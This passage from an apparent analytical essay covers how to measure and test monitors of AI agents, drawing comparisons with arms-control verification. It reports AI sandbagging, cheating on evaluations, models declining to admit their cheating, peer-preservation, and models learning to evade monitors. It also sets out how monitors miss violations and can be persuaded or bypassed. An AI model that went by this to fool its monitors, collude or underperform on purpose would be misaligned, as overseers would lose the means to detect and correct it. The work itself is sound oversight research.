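An AI developer usually chooses the monitor for its own agent, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors, and often picks a model closely related to the agent. Models from different families make less correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions, measured an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad actions, lowering the correlation by that much would reduce the share both miss from 5.8% to 4.1%. The paper's panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but unlike Kohli's panel, it clearly outperformed every individual member.

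The benefit disappears if the unfamiliar model is a worse monitor. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of true and false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' internal activity, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly under another method.

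The formula shows that a less correlated monitor doesn't improve a pair if it misses too much on its own. If two monitors each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, both miss 4.2% of cases. If the developer replaces one with a monitor from another family that misses 15%, and the correlation falls to 0.26, both miss 4.3%. A developer should therefore measure what each pair misses instead of assuming that a monitor from another family makes the pair better.

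Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. The method can't detect cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

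A copy of the agent is the least independent monitor. If the agent writes insecure code because it doesn't know about a flaw, another copy will probably overlook the flaw too. A copy has the knowledge to recognise a deliberate violation, but might choose not to report it.

A model may be too lenient about its own work even if it doesn't intend to collude. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to rate the quality or risk of actions, including code they had just written. Each model rated the same action both in the conversation that produced it and in a new conversation, where it appeared as material from a user.

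When one model rated code in a new conversation, it scored correct code above incorrect code 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it rated its code in the same response that produced it. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code when they reviewed it as their own earlier work. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written something did not cause the bias by itself. The easiest precaution is therefore to start a new conversation for every review, even if the monitor is a copy of the agent. This removes the influence of the earlier conversation but not the errors that both copies learned in training.

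### What the agent may tell its monitor

An agent can still persuade an honest and capable monitor. Agents often explain their work well, and a monitor that reads a convincing reason for deleting a file may stop checking whether the user asked for the deletion. The developer can limit this by giving the monitor the user's instructions and independent records of what happened, and by restricting the agent's account to a few fixed fields. Short, fixed answers also leave less room for hidden messages than free text.

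Hiding everything the agent writes from the monitor would also hide the agent's reasoning, which is useful evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that giving a weak monitor more compute per review helped more when the monitor could read this reasoning. The agent's answers to follow-up questions also helped.

As a compromise, the monitor can judge the records and save its verdict before it reads the agent's reasoning. If the reasoning makes it more suspicious, it raises an alarm. If the reasoning would make it withdraw an alarm, a person reviews the case. The agent can still use its explanation to avoid raising suspicion, but it can't get an existing alarm withdrawn without human review. This would take more staff time, because people would have to review many alarms that the agent had truthfully explained.

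### Human checks of a random share

A developer that reviews only the cases where two monitors disagree will miss any case where both monitors make the same mistake. People also need to check some of the cases that every monitor cleared.

Suppose agents commit 1,000 violations in 100,000 tasks, and two monitors together miss 55 of the violations (5.5%). If people review a random 1% of the tasks that both monitors passed, and recognise every violation they see, they have a 42% chance of finding at least one of the 55. Reviewing 5%, or about 5,000 tasks, raises the chance to 94%.

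The reviewers should work from the original records before seeing the monitors' verdicts, or they may repeat the monitors' errors. People also make the same mistakes as each other, but probably less often than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

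The cases picked for random checks should stay secret until the monitors have finished. An auditor in Gujarat could lose a fee and future work over a bad result. An AI monitor may have nothing comparable at stake, so the developer uses the checks mainly to learn how well the monitor works.

### A monitor without stable interests

Theories of bribery assume that a supervisor has fairly stable goals, such as money, a career or a good reputation, so an employer can estimate what incentives will keep the supervisor honest. An AI monitor has no salary to lose, and after training it usually receives no reward for a correct report. Small changes in its instructions or context may also change how it judges the same action, as Khullar and colleagues found.

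Incentives still apply during training. An older proposal from economics is to pay enforcers enough that colluding is irrational, and Agarwal and colleagues apply it to the rewards of their AI auditor. Those rewards have to keep changing, because the solver and the auditor adapt to each other and don't reliably settle into good behaviour.

Training can also reproduce the problem of false accusations. If a monitor gains 9 points for a correct alarm and loses 1 for a false one, raising an alarm has a positive expected score whenever the chance of a violation is above 10%. If the developer raises the reward to 99 points to discourage silence, the threshold falls to 1%, and the monitor will accuse many more honest agents.

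These rewards shape what a monitor does in situations like those in its training. They don't guarantee that it will report a kind of violation it has never seen, or that it has reporting violations as a goal at all. A larger reward can't fix this the way a larger salary might for an inspector, because the monitor may have no stable preference for the reward to outweigh.

Moving staff between posts also works differently for AI. A monitor that starts each case with no memory can't build up favours with an agent, which removes one of the main reasons Tirole gives for collusion. But copies of the same model might all stay silent for the same reason without making a deal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes act to protect another model without being asked.

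A developer that finds its monitor unreliable can replace every copy at once, which no inspectorate can do with its staff. But if the replacement was trained on much the same data, it may fail on the same cases, and the developer will have to measure the replacement's errors before relying on it.

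## Testing a monitor against an opponent who adapts

A monitor's miss rate is hard to measure in real use, because unnoticed violations can't be counted. Testers instead stage violations and count how many the monitor catches, though a good score is easy to misread.

### What a run without misses proves

Suppose testers stage 300 violations, chosen at random from some collection, and the monitor catches them all. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If that rate were 1%, the monitor would catch all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and a higher rate would make a perfect score even less likely. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a miss, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

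| Trials | Upper limit on the miss rate after no misses | After one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

These limits hold only for violations drawn from the same collection as the tests, in the same proportions. Suppose testers know ten ways to steal from a warehouse and stage each one 30 times, and the monitor catches all 300 thefts. A thief then finds an eleventh way, which the monitor never detects. Another 3,000 trials of the first ten methods would not have revealed the problem.

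Even using only the ten tested methods, a well-informed thief may succeed more than 1% of the time. Thirty trials of one method only show that its miss rate is below about 10%, and the thief can use the weakest method every time. To show that each method's miss rate is below about 1%, the testers would need 300 trials of each, or 3,000 in all.

Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that anyone who applies a miss rate measured on staged violations to real use must first explain why those violations are informative about real use.

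### How to run the test

A real opponent chooses its own tactic, so the testers should choose theirs too. They need to know the monitor's code, its threshold, its past alarms and everything else about it except its keys and random draws. Without that knowledge, their result partly measures how well the designers kept the monitor's details secret.

When the monitor catches a tactic, the testers should find out why, revise the tactic and try again, recording how many attempts they needed. A tactic that works only on the fortieth attempt matters less if the opponent can try only once, as may be true of a state planning a single secret nuclear test. It matters more if the opponent is an AI agent with thousands of copies, which can make many attempts unless the developer reacts to the first alarm.

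The designers will want to repair each weakness and repeat the test. Reusing the same tactics shows whether the repairs worked, but the testers also need new tactics, because a monitor can learn to recognise 40 particular tricks without getting better at catching tricks it hasn't seen.

Everyone should agree on the highest acceptable false alarm rate before the test begins. Otherwise the designers could lower the monitor's alarm threshold after seeing which violations it missed, and catch them all by flagging nearly every case. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, set a limit of 3%. In a pilot, its checker raised two false alarms in 57 cases, or 3.5%, so it failed. One came from a rule that mistook an ordinary variable called "nc" for a networking program of the same name.

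Setting a fixed limit protected the study from wishful thinking, but 57 cases are too few to distinguish a false alarm rate of 3% from one of 3.5%. A checker with a true rate of exactly 3% would fail such a pilot about half the time.

The results should show how a monitor performs against the tactic it handles worst, as well as its average across all tactics. In this invented example, testers try five tactics equally often against two monitors with the same false alarm rate.

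| Tactic | Missed by monitor A | Missed by monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 9% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 2% | 9% |
| 5 | 36% | 12% |
| Average | 8% | 10% |

Monitor A has the better average, but an opponent who has studied both will get past A three times as often as B.

Chance can make a tactic look more effective than it is. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of attempts with each of 20 tactics, and testers try each tactic 50 times. There is a 54% chance that at least one tactic will appear to have a miss rate of 12% or more. Testers should therefore run new trials of the tactic that looks most effective before they report its miss rate.

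A change to either side can make an old result obsolete. The developer may update the monitor, give the agent new tools or replace the agent with a more capable model. Replacing the agent is a particular concern because Taylor and colleagues found that some of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening faster than expected.

Testing only the finished model also starts too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such testing could not have caught it. Apollo wants outside testers to have the same access as the developer's employees, partly so they can check how the developer uses its monitors. Apollo has a commercial interest in the proposal because it sells monitoring software and performs such evaluations, but its point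 about timing still holds.

According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, such testers would check coverage, among other things. If a monitor misses 1% of the violations it sees but a company runs it on only 80% of its agents' work, about 21% of violations will go undetected, assuming they are spread evenly. An agent that knows where the monitor is absent could evade detection much more often.

### What arms control tests have shown

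Arms inspectors can rarely test a monitor hundreds of times on anything as large as a nuclear explosion. North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton. The sensor network of the test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, detected that test and those of 2009 and 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*.

North Korea had announced the 2006 test in advance and wanted other countries to know about it. The detection showed that the network could pick up a small explosion in practice, but not that it would catch one that a state had muffled. By the formula above, three detections in three tests would only put the miss rate below 63%. Confidence in the network rests much more on its performance with earthquakes and mining blasts, which provide far more trials.

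The CTBTO also rehearses the inspections that would follow a suspicious signal. For a five-week exercise in Jordan in 2014, experts from seven countries invented a state called Maridia, whose neighbour accused it of testing a nuclear bomb. Only the team running the exercise knew the true story. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) describes how the organisers set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals and added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analysed them.

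Forty inspectors had 30 days, rather than the up to 130 allowed under the treaty, to search 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea. The people playing Maridia's officials blamed the seismic signal on an earthquake and the gases on a factory making medical isotopes. They closed part of a quarry to the inspectors, citing security, and delayed the arrival of drilling equipment by several days.

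The inspectors picked out 29 areas of interest from the air and the ground, then concentrated on two. At the quarry they noticed cracked buildings, freshly ploughed land and a pipe with wires coming out of it. Soil gas there contained two radioactive isotopes of xenon and one of argon, which an expert considered strong evidence of a nuclear explosion.

The head of the CTBTO called it "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion from the organisation (CTBTO, *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, 2014). The leader of the evaluation team was more careful, telling the news agency IPS that the inspection exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and had gone better than the previous one, in Kazakhstan in 2008.

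The evaluator's judgement fits the evidence better. The organisers had compared 150 locations to find the best place to try out 15 inspection techniques, whereas a violator would look for a place where those techniques work badly. The organisers also supplied the gases, so the exercise tested whether inspectors would sample the right places and understand the results. The exercise could not show whether gas from a real explosion would have reached the surface.

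The exercise was probably most useful for the mistakes it exposed. Observers told Mackby that some inspectors had overlooked obvious signs, that the team had taken too few samples, and that a camera and some radiation detectors had broken down. Rodents chewed through cables almost every day. The CTBTO (2015) found that the mountains also limited the network of portable seismometers in ways the inspectors had not expected from their practice in Austria and Hungary. A monitor that works in one setting needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it in a very different one.

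Britain and Norway tested a different kind of inspection in 2008 and 2009, in which a state without nuclear weapons checks the dismantling of another state's warhead. In the scenario, the "Kingdom of Torland" was to dismantle its last ten nuclear bombs and invited the "Republic of Luvania" to verify the process for one of them (NORSAR, 2012). The two sides followed an invented treaty, and VERTIC observed.

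The UK government reported that both exercises had been successful. That is good evidence that the two sides could follow the procedure, but weak evidence about how often the procedure would miss cheating. To measure that, the hosts would have to swap or divert the mock weapon in some runs without the inspectors knowing which.

Exercises can also reveal problems between people. According to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, Los Alamos scientists reported after a similar American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 that participants' confidence in the process could be easily disrupted. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) lists confidence in verification as a separate area of research, alongside managed access and information barriers.

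Whole inspections cost too much to repeat often enough to estimate their miss rate. The Jordan exercise cost about $20 million, including donated equipment and staff, so the 59 successful runs needed to put the upper limit on the miss rate at 5% would cost more than $1 billion. Inspectorates can test seals, detectors and analysts many times for much less, and use full exercises to check whether the parts work together.

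### An auditing game with five AI models

AI researchers can stage violations much more easily. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested methods for detecting sandbagging, in which an AI model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model that hid a dangerous ability this way might reach users without the right safeguards.

One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test, and three were honest but could have harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer. A second team, the auditors, had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained them.

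The rules defined success before the game began. The auditors had to be at least 90% confident of sandbagging for each model that was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident for any honest model, so they could not win by accusing every model. A referee also had to find their evidence clear enough.

In an easier trial game, in which the first team made only a token effort, the auditors' methods mostly worked, though they missed one of two sandbaggers. In the real game, the auditors spent 160 hours of work on the first phase and judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they judged fit for use was a sandbagger.

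The second phase gave them another 80 hours and allowed them to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one honest model, but withdrew their correct suspicion of the other sandbagger. They ended up classifying two of the five models correctly, while random guessing would average two and a half.

| Method | How well it worked |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Missed sandbagging and made honest models look suspicious |
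| Asking or prompting the models to do better | Unreliable, though it gave one correct warning |
| Probes of internal activity | More promising, but quirks caused false alarms and the auditors did not trust the results |
| Training on one correct example of the test task | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but also improved some honest models |

The last method, training the model, is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. If the model's score jumps after training, the model may have been holding back or may have learned something new. This uncertainty may not matter much in a safety test, because the tester mainly wants to know what the model can do at its best. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training as a short-term remedy.

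The auditors ran out of time to train every model on every task. Later analysis suggested they could have caught the second sandbagger and cleared another honest model. That analysis is weaker evidence than a result from the game itself, because the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging.

The game gives no reliable error rates, because it had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those in the trial. The first team also directly trained the sandbaggers to underperform. A model that reasoned its way to underperforming might be easier to catch, because it could reveal its plan, or harder, if it resisted the auditors' methods. Still, the researchers would have thought much better of their methods if they had stopped after the easy game.

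### Looking for cheating that the monitor missed

In the auditing game, the researchers knew which models were guilty, but researchers who study unprompted misconduct have to find the cases first. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often five models broke the rules of simulated hacking tasks, for example by searching the internet for the solution. An AI monitor read the record of each run and flagged any cheating.

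The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates from UK AISI's study, which ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. UK AISI had revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and it tested the monitor on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. The published study doesn't give the share missed, and UK AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

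The missing figure could make a large difference to the estimated rate of cheating. If all 67 alarms were correct and the monitor missed 20% of cheating, GPT-5.4 cheated in about 84 runs, or 18%. If the monitor missed half, the true rate was 28%.

Comparing a monitor with human reviewers can understate how much it misses if the reviewers find only the obvious cases. Suppose 100 runs contain cheating, and people find the 40 most obvious. The monitor catches 38 of these, so it appears to miss 5%. If it catches only 30 of the other 60, its true miss rate is 32%. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes the same criticism of OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged independently. That agreement is weak evidence that the monitor misses little if the employees noticed only obvious misconduct.

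The models' own accounts would be a worse standard. When UK AISI asked the models about their cheating, they did not consistently admit it and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also had gaps. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides how much to write before each action.

### Planting violations to measure misses

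A planted violation is a staged case that testers slip into the monitor's ordinary work. Since they know how many they planted, they can count how many the monitor misses while it is in use. Airports do this when they insert the image of a gun into an X-ray of a passenger's bag and see whether the operator reports it. A test-ban organisation could insert an artificial explosion into the records its analysts review, as long as it revealed that the explosion was artificial before anyone accused a country.

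OpenAI and Anthropic both test the monitors of their internal agents with artificial records that contain harmful actions. GovAI, a research institute, says the companies publish too little for outsiders to judge the results. For example, Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these records, but a later filter can discard some flagged records before a person sees them.

Losses at each stage compound. If a monitor flags 90% of planted violations, the filter passes on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of what they receive, the company catches 54%. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of planted violations that remains after each stage, the share of agents' work that they monitor, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

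A planted violation is useful only if the monitor can't tell it from a real one. Suppose testers plant 200 violations and the monitor catches 190, an apparent miss rate of 5%. If 150 of them came from the same template and the monitor has learned to recognise that template, it may have caught all 150 and only 40 of the other 50. Its miss rate for violations it can't recognise as plants is then 20%. Testers can look for this problem by writing plants in several unrelated ways and comparing the miss rates.

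Human reviewers can also learn to expect planted violations. If a company's agents commit 60 serious violations in a period and its testers plant another 300, five in six violations that reviewers could see will be planted. Reviewers may then take all violations less seriously. The company can reduce this problem by planting fewer violations over a longer time, and by telling reviewers which ones were planted only after they have made their decisions.

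### Planting targets to expose intruders

A planted target tests the monitored party instead of the monitor. It might be a password that opens nothing, or a file of invented secrets that nobody needs for their work. Anyone who uses it sets off an alarm. The alarm works even if nobody knows how an intruder got in or what a suspicious action looks like, and honest users should rarely set it off.

For example, a company might store 50 passwords, five of them false. An intruder who tries ten at random has a 69% chance of using at least one false one. The company can announce that some passwords are false without weakening the method, as long as it keeps secret which ones. If the intruder learns to recognise four of the five, perhaps because they are newer than the rest, the chance of catching it falls to 22%. The company should therefore make the false passwords look like the real ones and replace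 them from time to time.

Impossible tasks work in a similar way. If a coding agent passes a test that no honest solution can pass, the pass is evidence of cheating. *Truthgate* gave such tasks to three of Anthropic's models and used an AI judge to read the records. The judge caught all 55 cases in which the models cheated unprompted, which puts its miss rate for that kind of cheating below about 5%. It also caught all 140 cheats that the researchers had scripted. It raised no false alarms on 20 innocent decoys, but with so few decoys, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

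A model remarked that its task looked like a test in only one of 570 ordinary runs, and in none of the 360 runs in which the researchers said that an AI reviewer would check for cheating. This suggests that the tasks were fairly realistic, but the count excludes any evaluation awareness that a model did not write down.

Impossible tasks also show how an agent behaves when it cannot succeed honestly, which may be very different from how it behaves on ordinary work. A high rate of cheating on them is a warning about the agent, but it doesn't measure how often the agent cheats on other tasks.

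### Keeping the test out of training

A developer that finds misconduct will want to train the model to stop. But if it penalises the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the model may just learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, like the model in the earlier example that stopped mentioning its cheating. The monitor is then no longer a good test of the model.

The developer can keep a second monitor that plays no part in training. If the first monitor's alarms fall by 90% and the second's by only 40%, the model has probably learned to evade the first monitor as well as to behave better. The two monitors should share as few blind spots as possible.

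Taylor and colleagues built this precaution into their game. They barred the team that prepared the models from training them against detectors that read internal activity, to represent a developer that keeps such detectors for testing only. Their fairly encouraging results for probes therefore do not apply to a developer that trains against its probes.

Choosing between models by their test results can also make a test unreliable, even if no model was trained on it. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that each commit a violation in 1% of tasks, but in different ways. The test monitor misses 10% of the violations by nine of the versions and 50% by the tenth, so it flags the nine in 0.9% of tasks and the tenth in 0.5%. The developer releases the tenth because it looks safest, although its conduct is no better and its violations are the hardest to detect. Before release, the developer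 should test the chosen version with a monitor that had no influence on the choice.
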